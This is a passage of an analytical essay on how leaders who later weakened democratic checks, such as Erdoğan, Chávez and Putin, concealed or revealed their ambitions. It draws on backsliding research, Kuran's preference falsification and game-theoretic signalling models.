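# Concealed ambition in the early careers of leaders who later seized power

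## What it means for an ambition to be concealed

Most democratic declines of the twentieth century began with a coup, a foreign intervention or a president who suspended the constitution. Since the end of the Cold War, another route has become common. A leader wins a reasonably fair election and then, over several years and mostly by legal means, weakens the courts, the legislature, the press and the electoral authorities until they can no longer stop or remove the government. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Vladimir Putin in Russia and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey all came to power through elections and had at some point spoken as democrats. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute, counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005.

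These leaders first need voters, party colleagues, and sometimes a patron to give them power. What those people could have known depends on what the leader aimed to do at the time. In the strict sense, a person has a concealed ambition if they already aim to hold power without effective checks and keep that aim out of public view. Many careers that seem to fit this definition in hindsight may not meet it.

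### Four patterns that look alike afterwards

- The leader had the aim and hid it. Erdoğan's secularist critics read his turn from Islamist mayor to democratic reformer this way.
- The aim was visible, and people discounted it. Chávez had led a failed coup six years before Venezuelans elected him president in 1998.
- The aim formed in office. Viktor Orbán left office in Hungary when he lost the 2002 election and turned on the courts and the press after his return in 2010, which fits an aim that came late.
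- The leader wanted a policy and removed the checks that stood in its way. Rafael Correa of Ecuador promised a "Citizens' Revolution", and the constituent assembly that voters granted him sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess.

All four can lead to a new constitution, compliant courts, an intimidated press and longer terms. Correa's case shows how hard they are to tell apart. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) treats his measures, like Erdoğan's, as predictable reactions to recent history. Hostile media, street protest and the decisions of legislators and judges had forced each of Correa's three elected predecessors out of office early, and a president who expects the same treatment has a defensive reason to weaken those institutions. He also had a programme, and poverty and inequality fell sharply under it. But his government redrew electoral districts, made journalists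 legally liable for information that the state did not consider true and "contextualized", and abolished presidential term limits. He then stepped down and backed a successor, who broke with him. The political scientist Melis Laebens thinks that without electoral constraints he would have picked someone more loyal. These facts fit both a defensive or programmatic motive and a desire for power, and a leader can have both. A leader who removes a check to carry out a programme also gains power, and may come to want it for itself.

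Whether an ambition is concealed matters to anyone choosing a leader, because it affects which safeguards can work. If the aim is hidden, private remarks or old colleagues may reveal it. If it is visible but discounted, more information would not have helped, because people misjudged what they already had. A leader who wants a policy may be sincere in every speech, so the useful evidence is how that person treats those who obstruct it. If the aim forms in office, no inquiry before the election could have found it, and only limits that bind the leader afterwards can help.

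### Attempts and outcomes

Bermeo introduced the term "executive aggrandizement" for the process in which elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them. These changes are made by vote or legal decree, so the leader can present each one as the result of a democratic mandate.

In *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, Laebens (2023) defines aggrandizement more sharply. An elected leader is aggrandizing if they carry out, or visibly try to carry out, changes that weaken both horizontal accountability (oversight by courts, the legislature and other state bodies) and vertical accountability (to voters and the opposition) without suspending democratic institutions altogether. She requires both because a change to only one may be ordinary institutional experimentation, whereas a government that attacks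 judges and fair elections at about the same time probably wants to escape control altogether.

The outcome is called "autocratization", which Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, define as a substantial decline, in practice and not only on paper, in the core institutions that electoral democracy requires. The definition doesn't specify who caused the decline or why. It covers coups as well as slow erosion, and it applies to countries that were already autocratic. The usual measure comes from Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*. They use V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and draws on expert ratings. An episode begins when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. Other researchers often shorten this to "a fall of more than 10%", which is slightly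 different, because a tenth of the score is 0.08 for a country that starts at 0.80. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Autocratization Episodes* compares 26 ways to measure autocratization and reports major inconsistencies among them, though it too favours a 10% threshold.

An attempt to seize power is better evidence of ambition than its outcome, because success depends on judges, rivals, generals, the economy and luck, while the decision to try depends much more on the leader. Laebens found 26 cases of executive aggrandizement in democracies between 1989 and 2019, of which 22 had reached an outcome when she wrote. Six ended with the incumbent in lasting control. In eleven, the leader lost an election or left at the end of a permitted term, and in the other five the leader resigned, stepped aside or fell to an uprising. Trying was also dangerous, as at least ten of the sixteen leaders who had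 left office faced legal charges. A leader who takes that risk presumably wants lasting control, unless they have misjudged the odds, which Laebens thinks some did.

A count based on outcomes can miss a leader like Álvaro Uribe of Colombia. He extended his term limit once, tried and failed to extend it again, and gained influence over the judiciary. Media freedom worsened while he governed, but he left office and Colombian democracy survived. V-Dem's indicators did not flag him because one of the declines fell just short of statistical significance, so Laebens added him manually, using other research. An ambition may not appear in any dataset if the leader never gets the opportunity to act on it. Laebens left out Carlos Menem of Argentina, who also sought a further term, because she found too little evidence that he would attack electoral accountability, but she concedes that he might have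 been more aggressive toward the press had he faced fewer constraints.

A leader's attempt to weaken constraints on their power shows that they wanted more freedom to act at the time, but not when they began to want it. A court-packing bill in a second term is therefore weak evidence about whether the leader was sincere in the first campaign. The attempt doesn't establish the motive either. Bermeo notes that it is often difficult to prove that an institutional change has "a nefarious purpose", because established democracies frequently rewrite their electoral and media laws, and the institutions under attack sometimes shelter corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners.

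### Visible to whom, and when

Whether an ambition is visible depends on who is looking. Voters have speeches, manifestos and any public record. Manifestos are nearly useless for detecting a concealed ambition, because parties with weak democratic commitments routinely profess support for democracy in them. *Walking the Talk* (Medzihorsky and Lindberg, 2024) gives a German example from 2017. The far-right AfD's manifesto scored 4.08 on a standard measure of favourable mentions of democracy and the centre-right CDU's scored 0.74, so a voter relying on the manifestos would have wrongly concluded that the CDU was less committed to democracy than the AfD.

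Careful voters can also misjudge a government. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg 2025) models a government that passes a reform that might enable later abuses. Citizens must decide whether to keep the government in office without knowing its intentions. In the model, their support can lead to democratic decline even when they firmly oppose authoritarian rule, and a survey experiment in Poland supported the model's implications. An electorate's support for a later autocrat is therefore poor evidence that it saw the danger and accepted it.

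Close associates know more than the public. They hear what a politician says when no journalist is present, and the backers who chose Putin had watched him at work, while the public had only a short record to go on. But associates have careers at stake, and they may believe they can manage the person they are promoting. Their knowledge often becomes public years later, in memoirs by people with a reason to look either far-sighted or innocent.

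Specialists can compare a case with others, but they still disagree. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes how people committed to defending democracy split over whether there is any threat at all. They have learned to recognise violent takeovers and totalitarian ideologies, but have more difficulty recognising a threat that takes the form of legal, seemingly democratic reform. Historians see the most because they have archives and testimony that nobody had at the time. They also know how events turned out, which both helps and hinders their judgement.

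A warning sign that was missing from the campaign and appears in the second year of government, though late, may still come in time to matter. Laebens estimates that a leader normally needs at least two terms to build a dominance that elections and courts can no longer break, and can do it sooner only where institutions are already fragile. Of the nine aggrandizing leaders in her set who governed for more than two terms, five achieved a lasting takeover.

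### What a warning sign is worth

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. In political biography, it leads writers to select and interpret evidence to fit the outcome. They treat an ambiguous remark from 1995 as a clue to a leader's ambition, and either treat ten conciliatory remarks from the same year as attempts to conceal it or leave them out.

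Hindsight can also affect expert ratings. Medzihorsky and Lindberg's Anti-Pluralism Index rates, from 0 to 1, how far a party's leaders lacked commitment before an election to democratic rules, the legitimacy of opponents, non-violence and minority rights. Chávez's party scores 0.95 for 1998, the year he first won. However, the underlying dataset dates from 2020, so the experts rated that campaign knowing what Chávez did over the next two decades. The survey asks only about conduct before the election, which helps but can't remove that knowledge. Experts could base Chávez's rating partly on a coup attempt that no one disputes, but ratings that depend on the tone of old speeches deserve more suspicion.

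Laebens worries that experts have come to use Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary as templates for interpreting events elsewhere. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, Treisman (2024) argues that objective evidence shows much less backsliding than many people believe.

A second error is to study only the leaders who did seize power, which methodologists call selection on the outcome. Even if every later autocrat had once praised strong leadership, that would be informative only if we also knew how many ordinary politicians praised it and then left office on schedule. Laebens complains that research has concentrated on the dramatic cases and largely overlooked failed attempts, and she admits that her own list probably misses some failures too. If so, the true rate of success is lower than six in 22. Silvio Berlusconi's party scored 0.72 on the Anti-Pluralism Index in 2001, yet according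 to Medzihorsky and Lindberg, Italy's institutions survived his governments more or less intact. Books about the early signs of dictatorship leave him out, and omitting such cases makes the signs look more reliable than they are.

The remedy is to count both groups. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait or outcome in question before anything is known about the individual. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a sign is among those who have the trait than among those who do not. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in odds:

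posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Medzihorsky and Lindberg examined 771 elections in democracies between 1970 and 2018 and found that the country was autocratizing the following year in 92 cases. The base rate is therefore 12%, or prior odds of about 1 to 7. They class a winning party as anti-pluralist if it scores above 0.43 on the index. Such parties had won 56 of the 92 elections followed by autocratization (61%) and 137 of the other 679 (20%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of about 2 to 5, so the probability of autocratization the year after an anti-pluralist win is 29%.

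The sign more than doubles the risk, but an anti-pluralist winner is still more likely than not to preside over no such decline in the following year. The resulting probability depends heavily on the base rate. In a group where only one person in a hundred will go wrong, the same sign raises the probability from 1% to about 3%.

The factor of 3 may overstate how useful the sign is, because the 771 cases include parties defending office as well as newcomers. Experts rating a governing party could draw on what it had already done with power, but a first-time candidate has no such record.

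An ambition is concealed when ambitious and sincere politicians say the same things equally often. The likelihood ratio of what they say is then 1, so the odds that a given politician is ambitious are the same after the campaign as before it.

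## Why would-be rulers hide their aims and why observers cannot tell

A politician who wants unchecked power has an obvious reason to hide this, since few voters would knowingly agree to it. It is harder to explain why voters, colleagues and experts so often fail to notice. The economist Timur Kuran has studied how people misstate what they want and how this misleads others. More recently, political scientists have built formal models in which a leader with a hidden ambition and a sincere reformer act the same way for different reasons.

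### Kuran's account of citizens

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everybody. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told listeners in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came. Both regimes had many enemies, but most hid their hostility, so nobody could count them.

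Kuran calls the position a person would take in a secret ballot their private preference, and the one they convey to others their public preference. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*.

Three payoffs can affect what a person says. The intrinsic payoff comes from the political outcome itself. The reputational payoff is the reward or punishment other people give for the stated opinion. The expressive payoff, which Kuran's 1989 article calls integrity, is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks. An early Kuran paper, which the blog post *Quick Take* quotes, uses the expressive payoff to explain why people sometimes oppose a popular policy even when they know they are powerless and speaking will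 hurt their standing.

The 1989 model has only two of the three:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the private preference and y the public one, both on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). R is the reputational payoff, and N is the payoff from integrity, which shrinks as the gap between x and y grows. Kuran leaves out the intrinsic payoff because one citizen has almost no influence on who governs, and so treats the outcome as given.

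Supporters of a movement give each other company and a sense of importance, so the reputational benefit of joining the opposition grows with its expected share of support. Each person therefore has a threshold of expected opposition support above which they will publicly switch sides. Those who dislike the government most have the lowest thresholds.

In one of Kuran's numerical examples, public support for the opposition can settle at zero or at 100%, and the tipping point is 20%. If people expect the opposition to have 15% support, those who were considering a switch decide against it and support falls to zero. If they expect 25%, the most discontented switch first, then slightly less discontented people follow, and so on until everyone has joined. In another example, nobody openly supports the opposition even though a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, privately wants exactly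 what it wants.

A minor event can therefore bring down a regime that looked unshakeable a month before. In an interview for Persuasion, Kuran told Yascha Mounk that we could easily foresee such upheavals if people had their preferences written on their foreheads. He added that people dislike falsifying their preferences, which is part of why they switch quickly once it is safe.

### What carries over to a leader

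Kuran wrote about people under pressure from a government or from their neighbours. Lomasky, reviewing the book, picks out its analyses of the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, the persistence of caste in India and the scarcity of open opposition to affirmative action in the United States. The 1989 model rules out an ambitious leader who hides an aim, because it assumes that the leaders of both parties are committed to a fixed agenda and that only the citizens choose what to reveal.

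To apply the account to a leader, one has to put the intrinsic payoff back in. What a candidate says can affect who governs, and the candidate cares a great deal about that. A moderate statement that the candidate does not believe is then worth making if

gain in reputation + (increase in the chance of power × value of power) > loss of integrity

For an ordinary citizen the middle term is close to zero. For a candidate it may be larger than the other two together.

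In Kuran's model, people with the strongest convictions are the last to misstate them, because they lose the most by doing so. He uses this to explain why some of the Shah's supporters held out, at great risk, even after the Shah had fallen. The prediction can reverse for a candidate with a strong desire for unchecked power, who also gains the most from hiding it. A politician's record of consistent moderation under pressure is therefore weaker evidence of moderation than the same record would be in a private citizen.

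Much of the literature on hidden agendas also conflates hiding an aim out of fear with hiding it to win. A politician who faces prison or a party ban for an opinion may conceal it without wanting unchecked power. Evidence that someone concealed their religion, economic programme or sympathy for a banned movement shows that they falsified a preference, but not that they aimed to escape courts and elections.

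Kuran's account of the Iranian revolution includes future rulers who kept their views to themselves. Several clerics who became prominent after the revolution, among them Ayatollah Beheshti, had been quite restrained in their criticism until just before it, and some had served in organisations linked to the Shah's government. Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was open about his hostility to the Shah but hid his doubts about the revolution's success. In public he insisted that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to end the unrest.

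Kuran also writes that Khomeini managed to be "all things to all people". The poor saw a man who would redistribute wealth, and Marxists saw a democrat who would leave them free to prepare their own revolution. He may have deceived them deliberately, but a coalition can also misread a leader who never lies to it, if each group listens for what it wants to hear. It is unclear from Kuran's account how much was deception and how much was misreading.

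Leaders may reveal a hidden aim once the people who could have punished them for it can no longer do so, because they then have less reason to conceal it. By then, the courts and the press may already be too weak to act on the information.

### Why associates say nothing at the time

Preference falsification, Kuran's term for misstating one's real views under social pressure, describes a leader's colleagues better than it describes the leader. A minister or party official usually cannot stop a popular leader alone, and can easily lose a career by trying. Kuran's ordinary citizen is in roughly the same position but has less information than the colleague.

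Suppose ten colleagues all privately distrust a leader. Two of them would speak up if one other person had already done so. The third needs two others to go first, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody speaks, and an outsider sees ten loyal supporters. But if one of the first two loses patience and speaks alone, the other follows, then the third, and soon all ten have come forward, even though the amount of private doubt is nearly the same as before.

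The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, treats silence of this kind as an equilibrium, in which each person's silence is a sensible response to everyone else's. He concludes that an apparent consensus can then be evidence of nothing. For a biographer, the absence of complaints from a leader's early circle is therefore weak evidence of innocence, at least where complaining would have brought them harm. It isn't evidence of guilt either, because colleagues with no doubts are just as quiet.

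Later testimony is also hard to use because, as Kuran notes, people backdate their loss of faith in the old order after a revolution, and those who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say that they did so only to avoid reprisals. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century historian of the French Revolution, found Frenchmen of all backgrounds trying to conceal what they had thought before 1789, so he relied almost entirely on documents from before the revolution. In the experiments that Kuran cites, subjects who had learned an outcome overestimated what others could have foreseen, and training reduced this error but did not eliminate it. A colleague's diary from the time is therefore much better evidence than the same colleague's later memoir.

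### One reform, two kinds of government

Kuran's account explains why people do not say what they want, but leaders also act, and one might hope that their actions give them away. The model in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* by Chiopris and colleagues shows how actions can fail to do this as well. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, set out an earlier version of it in enough detail to follow step by step. (Monika Nalepa, a political scientist who works on Poland, is an author of both.)

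1. The government is one of two types. With probability α it is a closet autocrat, and otherwise it is an ideologue, who has extreme policy goals but no wish to escape control. Only the government knows which it is.
2. The government proposes an institutional reform of size ρ, between 0 and 1. A bigger reform lets it carry out a more extreme policy. It also gives a closet autocrat more to abuse later.
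3. Voters see the size of the reform. They do not see the type.
4. Voters keep the government or replace it with a challenger who would leave policy at the status quo, 0.
5. A government that stays in office chooses its policy. Both types would like a policy of 1, so both go as far as the reform allows. The closet autocrat goes on to use the reform to gain power.

The voters want some change, to a policy β between 0 and 1. They lose (ρ − β)² from a policy that differs from this, and a further ρ² if the government turns out to be a closet autocrat. Replacing the government costs them β², because policy then stays at 0. If both types propose the same reform, voters learn nothing from it and still believe that the chance of an autocrat is α. They keep the government if

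(ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β², which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α)

Voters thus accept bigger reforms when they want more change and when they think closet autocrats are rare. With β at 0.4 and α at 10%, they accept any reform up to 0.73. If α rises to 50%, the limit drops to 0.53. The limit stays above zero even when voters are certain they face an autocrat, because in this version a small reform gives an autocrat little to abuse.

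Ideologues and autocrats both want the largest reform that voters will tolerate, so both propose it, and voters cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. Economists call this pooling. In the example, a reform of 0.73 leaves voters about 0.05 better off than if they had replaced the government, provided it is an ideologue, and about 0.48 worse off if it is an autocrat. When the odds are nine to one that it is an ideologue, the expected gain and loss cancel out, and keeping the government is a reasonable gamble. One time in ten, the government is an autocrat and voters regret keeping it. The paper's central result is thus that citizens who firmly oppose authoritarian rule can still help to bring it about.

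Nalepa gave a Polish example in a 2021 talk summarised in The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* (2021). Poland imposed a retirement age of 65 on judges and made it easier for the ruling party to appoint new leaders to the Supreme Court. The change removed communist-era holdovers and made the courts more efficient. It also let the government fill the court with its own supporters, so both an ideologue and a closet autocrat could have wanted it.

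Voters may keep such governments even when nothing is concealed. In a model by Milan Svolik that Grillo and colleagues also review, voters can see that the incumbent is manipulating elections, and those with extreme policy views tolerate it to get the policies they want. The election result looks the same as under concealment. Better information could help voters who are uncertain, but would do little for those who have already decided to accept the manipulation for the sake of those policies.

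Evidence from Poland suggests that uncertainty and partisanship are hard to separate in practice. In a survey experiment in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, supporters of both the governing party and the opposition judged a reform of checks and balances to be well meant when their own side proposed it and malicious when the other side did. The model assumes that all voters share one estimate of α. If each side has its own estimate, a government needs to look harmless only to its own supporters, who already want to believe it.

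### What seeing one reform reveals

Full pooling, in which both types act alike, is an extreme case. More often, one type is somewhat more likely than the other to take a given step, so the step is some evidence of a person's type.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of leaders are closet autocrats, and that 80% of closet autocrats choose a certain reform, compared with 40% of sincere leaders. Among 1,000 leaders, 80 of the 100 closet autocrats and 360 of the 900 sincere leaders choose the reform. Closet autocrats are therefore 80 of the 440 leaders who choose it, or about 18%. An observer who sees the reform should be more worried than before, but the odds are still more than four to one that the leader is sincere.

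If closet autocrats had chosen the reform as often as sincere leaders did, 40% of the time, seeing it would have left the observer's estimate at 10%.

Several weak signs can add up. Two independent signs of the same strength would bring the probability to about 31%, three to 47% and four to 64%. But independence is hard to find. An ideologue who wants to break an old elite may change the courts, pass a new media law and purge the civil service, all as parts of one plan. Counting these as three separate signs would overstate the case against that leader.

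Moderate leaders can also imitate would-be autocrats. In a model by Grillo and Carlo Prato, a leader with fairly moderate goals deliberately attacks democratic institutions and then retreats. Voters who had expected the worst are relieved and reward the leader for retreating. A leader who looks like an autocrat in the first year may therefore be an opportunist with no ambition to become one.

### When a crisis gives everyone a reason

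Emergencies make the problem worse, because a sincere leader may need to restrict freedoms. Jelnov and Senkov (2026), in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, model this with three players: an incumbent, an opposition and a citizen. The incumbent is either dictatorial or benevolent. Both the incumbent and the opposition know whether the country is in danger, but the citizen does not. If the incumbent imposes restrictions, the opposition can call a protest, which succeeds only if the citizen joins. A dictatorial incumbent who imposes restrictions unopposed becomes an autocrat.

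Three patterns of behaviour are stable in the model (considering only strategies without randomisation):

- Neither type ever restricts, because both expect a successful protest. The country keeps its freedoms and is unprotected in a real emergency.
- The dictatorial type always restricts, and the benevolent type does so only in a real emergency.
- Both types restrict only in a real emergency.

In the second pattern a restriction tells the citizen something. If μ is the share of dictatorial incumbents and ρ now stands for the probability of a real emergency, the citizen who sees a restriction should believe that the incumbent is dictatorial with probability

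μ / (μ + (1 − μ)ρ)

If μ is 10% and real emergencies occur half the time, the probability that an incumbent who issues the decree is dictatorial is again about 18%. If real emergencies occur only one time in ten, it rises to 53%. The same decree is therefore much more suspicious in calm times than in a pandemic or a war. In the third pattern, the citizen learns nothing about the incumbent, and a dictatorial one still takes power when a real emergency comes.

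The opposition can see whether the emergency is real, but its protests may not convince citizens, because some oppositions are "radical" in the model's sense and protest against every restriction. A citizen who thinks that dictators are rare and that the opposition may be radical will assume that a protest is a false alarm and stay at home. A moderate opposition foresees this and doesn't call one. If everyone knew that the opposition was moderate, a protest would prove that the incumbent was dictatorial, the citizen would join, and a dictatorial incumbent would not dare to impose restrictions without a real emergency. The model leaves out the varied interests of democracy's defenders, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, also produce competing views about how to respond.

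Jelnov and Senkov apply this model to Russia in April 2001, when the state-owned company Gazprom took control of NTV, the main television channel critical of the government. Putin called it an economic dispute in which the state would not interfere. The liberal opposition called protests, which drew only 5,000 to 10,000 people. On their reading, most Russians did not yet suspect Putin of dictatorial aims and thought the opposition was defending the channel's wealthy owner. The case fits the model, but nobody measured either belief as the model defines it, and Jelnov and Senkov chose the case knowing how it ended.

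Another of their examples is Franklin D. Roosevelt, who broke with American tradition by winning four presidential elections, during the Depression and the Second World War. He died in office before the war ended, and they argue that we cannot know whether he believed that extraordinary times required his leadership or wanted to expand his personal authority.

### What makes a signal worth believing

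A promise to respect the courts is easy to make and does not bind the person who makes it. Economists call such promises cheap talk. Cheap talk can be useful between people who want the same thing, but closet autocrats want voters to believe them as much as sincere candidates do, so both make the promise.

A sacrifice can mislead voters when it is equally hard for a sincere leader and a closet autocrat. Suppose the public's trust is worth 10 to the sincere leader and 30 to the closet autocrat, who expects to turn it into unchecked power. Both will make a sacrifice of 8 to win that trust, so voters cannot use it to tell them apart. Only the closet autocrat will make a sacrifice of 12. Years in prison or exile for a cause may be evidence of courage and conviction, but they do not show that someone would give up power, and a very ambitious person may be readier than most to endure them.

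An act is good evidence that a leader is sincere only if a closet autocrat would lose much more by doing it. The best evidence comes from acts that give up the power an autocrat wants. Sincere leaders who give an independent body control over judicial appointments lose some convenience, while closet autocrats lose much of the power they want. The act also has to be hard to reverse, since a leader who plans to repeal the arrangement after the next election has given up very little.

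Suppose that one leader in ten is a closet autocrat, and that 60% of sincere leaders and 10% of closet autocrats would accept such a limit. The probability that a leader is a closet autocrat then falls to about 2% for one who accepts and rises to 20% for one who refuses. Acceptance is therefore quite reassuring. Many sincere leaders also dislike being constrained, so refusal is only weak evidence of hidden ambition.

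Voters can try to create a signal of this kind themselves. In the model of Chiopris and colleagues, they may set the limit on reform so low that only an ideologue will stay within it, presumably because a closet autocrat values the reform for its own sake and doesn't find such a small one worth having. Grillo and colleagues point out that a government held to such a small reform cannot deliver the policy the voters wanted. According to The Stanford Daily, Nalepa similarly said in her talk that only politicians who leave the structure of government alone could win a citizen's full confidence, and that such politicians cannot carry out substantial institutional reform. A country with corrupt courts or a rigged electoral law may have good reason to risk allowing larger reforms.

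Any such test is weaker when closet autocrats are patient, because they will accept a strict limit for a term or two if passing the test leads to an office where the limit no longer applies.

### Where the models stop

The models show that even people who reason well can fail to tell closet autocrats from other politicians. They cannot show how often this happens, because the share of closet autocrats is an input and nobody knows its value in any real population of politicians. Several stable patterns can also exist under the same conditions, and the theory then does not predict which one a country will end up in.

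The models also have few players. Chiopris and colleagues include a government, an electorate and a challenger who makes no decisions. Neither they nor Jelnov and Senkov include the party colleagues and patrons who know a leader personally. Adding players can change a model's results. Grillo and colleagues describe a model in which a leader's own party could restrain him but is less likely to do so if he is charismatic, because it would probably lose the election if it removed him. When Jelnov and Senkov apply their model to Ukraine in 2013, they find that President Viktor Yanukovych should have backed down over suspending an agreement with the European Union once mass protests began. They explain his refusal by pressure from Russia, which is not in their model.

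The most important assumption for biography is that a leader's type is fixed, so each leader either is or is not a closet autocrat from the first move to the last. Kuran likewise takes private preferences as given. Real leaders may be unsure what they want, or want several things at once, as Correa perhaps did. Their aims can also change in office. A candidate who sincerely promises to respect the courts and attacks them eight years later was not concealing an aim when making the promise.

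## Erdoğan's turn from Islamist mayor to democratic reformer

As mayor of Istanbul in the 1990s, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared his support for Islamic law. By 2002 he had publicly changed his position and was promising to protect Turkey's secular state and take the country into the European Union. He became prime minister in March 2003, and by 2017 he had secured a presidency with few effective checks. Turks were already arguing about his sincerity when he was mayor, so even if he had a hidden aim, people openly suspected him of having one.

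### The mayor's record

Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, made the republic strictly secular, and its generals and senior judges saw themselves as guardians of its secularism. Erdoğan rose through Necmettin Erbakan's Islamist movement and was elected mayor of Istanbul in 1994 as the candidate of Erbakan's Welfare Party. *Turkey Waits and Wonders* (Fisher, 2002), a New York Times article from the week Erdoğan's new party won its first national election, reports that as mayor he proclaimed himself the city's imam, opened public meetings with prayers and banned alcohol in municipal restaurants.

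MEMRI's *Turkish PM Erdogan in Speech During Term As Istanbul Mayor* (2007) has extracts from a filmed speech in which Erdoğan said that nobody could be both secular and a Muslim. He also mocked the constitutional motto that sovereignty belongs to the people, saying that they held it only on polling day and that in essence it always belonged to God. MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, made a one-sided selection, and its list of other quotations comes from an online video. But most of those quotations are listed with a newspaper and date, so readers can check them. His declaration for sharia, for example, is from Milliyet of 21 November 1994.

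Erdoğan governed more mildly than he talked. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Mild Face of Radical Islam?* (June 1996) reported that two months after taking office he dropped his campaign talk of closing brothels and night clubs and turned to air pollution, water and rubbish collection. A carpet merchant told the paper that the mayor gave no serious grounds for worry. A veteran journalist accused him of *takiye*, which means acting in a way you don't believe. The reporter added that Erdoğan might simply want to avoid a clash with the army. So the main explanations people later gave for his conduct as prime minister were already circulating when he was mayor. The charge of takiye is weak evidence by itself, because those who make it can count both mild and harsh behaviour against the accused.

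### The tram remark

Erdoğan's most famous remark as mayor was that democracy is like a tram, which you ride to your destination and then leave. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Keep Calm, Erdogan* (2013) reports that he said it to an unnamed Milliyet journalist in the mid-1990s. Hazama (2026), in *Understanding the Rise and Strains of Erdoğan’s Political Dominance in Turkey*, dates it to 1996 and calls the vehicle a streetcar, while HuffPost's *Three Freedoms Erdogan Scorns but Saved His Regime* calls it a train. None of the three reproduces the interview or gives its exact date.

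Earlier accounts include the idea that democracy is a means, but not the comparison to a tram. In December 1998 MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, quoted Erdoğan as telling an interviewer that his reference was Islam and that "democracy is not an end in itself". Fisher's 2002 version is "For us, democracy is a means to an end." Hintz (2024), in *A Different "Turkish Model"*, quotes him as saying that democracy can never be a goal, only a "vehicle", citing a 2011 Hürriyet article. The Turkish word in that article's headline, *araç*, can mean a tool or a vehicle, so translation may explain some of the differences in wording.

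The wording matters because many committed democrats also value democracy as a means to peace or decent government, and would never give it up. The incriminating part of the remark, about getting off the tram, is less well documented, and even MEMRI's hostile list leaves it out. Erdoğan almost certainly said that democracy was a means, since two accounts from before he governed report it. He may well have added the part about the tram, but a biographer should give it less weight than its fame suggests.

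The Council on Foreign Relations points out that he also never said what the destination was. Secularists in the 1990s feared it was an Islamic state. By 2013 many Turks had concluded that he had always meant to step off once he had unrivalled power.

### What the party bans rewarded

Erdoğan's generation of Islamists had good reason to be careful about what they said. Under Articles 68 and 69 of the constitution, the Constitutional Court could dissolve any party whose programme conflicted with secularism. Hintz writes that the court closed two of Erbakan's earlier parties after the coups of 1971 and 1980. Erbakan nevertheless became Turkey's first Islamist prime minister in 1996. The next year the generals forced out his coalition without sending troops into the streets, and in 1998 the court dissolved his Welfare Party.

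Moderation in office had not saved the Welfare Party or swayed the prosecutor. According to MERIP's account from that year, Erbakan's government dropped its quasi-socialist economic programme, sold more state property than any previous government and accepted military ties with Israel. It even officially embraced secularism, though of the looser American kind. MERIP argued, against the prevailing view in Turkey, that Welfare had never meant to set up an Islamic republic and that secularists had overlooked its transformation. This argument is more useful than later ones like it because it was made before anyone could know what Erdoğan would do.

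In 1997 Erdoğan recited a poem with the line "The mosques are our barracks, the minarets are our bayonets." A court convicted him of inciting religious hatred in 1998, he lost the mayoralty, and he served four months in prison in 1999. The conviction also barred him from office, so he did not become prime minister until some months after his party won the election.

In 2001 the court closed Welfare's successor, the Virtue Party, and the movement split. Erbakan's old guard formed one party, while Erdoğan, Abdullah Gül and other younger politicians founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP) that August. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremism in Erdogan's AKP*, Islamists had to stop defining themselves as Islamists to win.

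Suppose two politicians had left prison in 1999, one convinced that the state should stay out of religion and the other convinced only that disagreeing with this was ruinous. Both would have founded a party that praised secularism, courted Europe, and said, as Erdoğan did in 2002, "I changed." This identical behavior is called pooling, and here the law enforced it, since a party that spoke like the old Welfare Party would soon have been banned. RFE/RL (2002), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that the AKP already faced a possible ban on the day it won.

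People who knew Erdoğan saw a change. The journalist Ruşen Çakır told Fisher that Erdoğan had first tried to be an Islamist Mandela, resisting in jail, and gave it up after a week. The columnist Fehmi Koru said Erdoğan had found that "radicalism is not the way to solve problems" and deserved the benefit of the doubt. Both descriptions are mostly about method, so they don't show whether he had stopped wanting an Islamic state or had stopped thinking he could get one.

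### Promises and reforms

The AKP campaigned on welfare for the needy, action against corruption, economic growth and, according to RFE/RL (2002), faster democratic reforms to qualify for the EU. The last pledge concerned the courts, the press and the rule of law, because the EU's entry criteria cover all three. On election night, Erdoğan told American reporters that his party would be the guarantor of secularism (Fisher, *Voters In Turkey Expel Leadership*, 2002). Prospect's *Is Europe big enough?*, written soon afterwards, held that many of the party's leaders saw democratisation as "an end in itself". It also noted that they had partisan reasons to want free expression, since their religious supporters expected to benefit from it.

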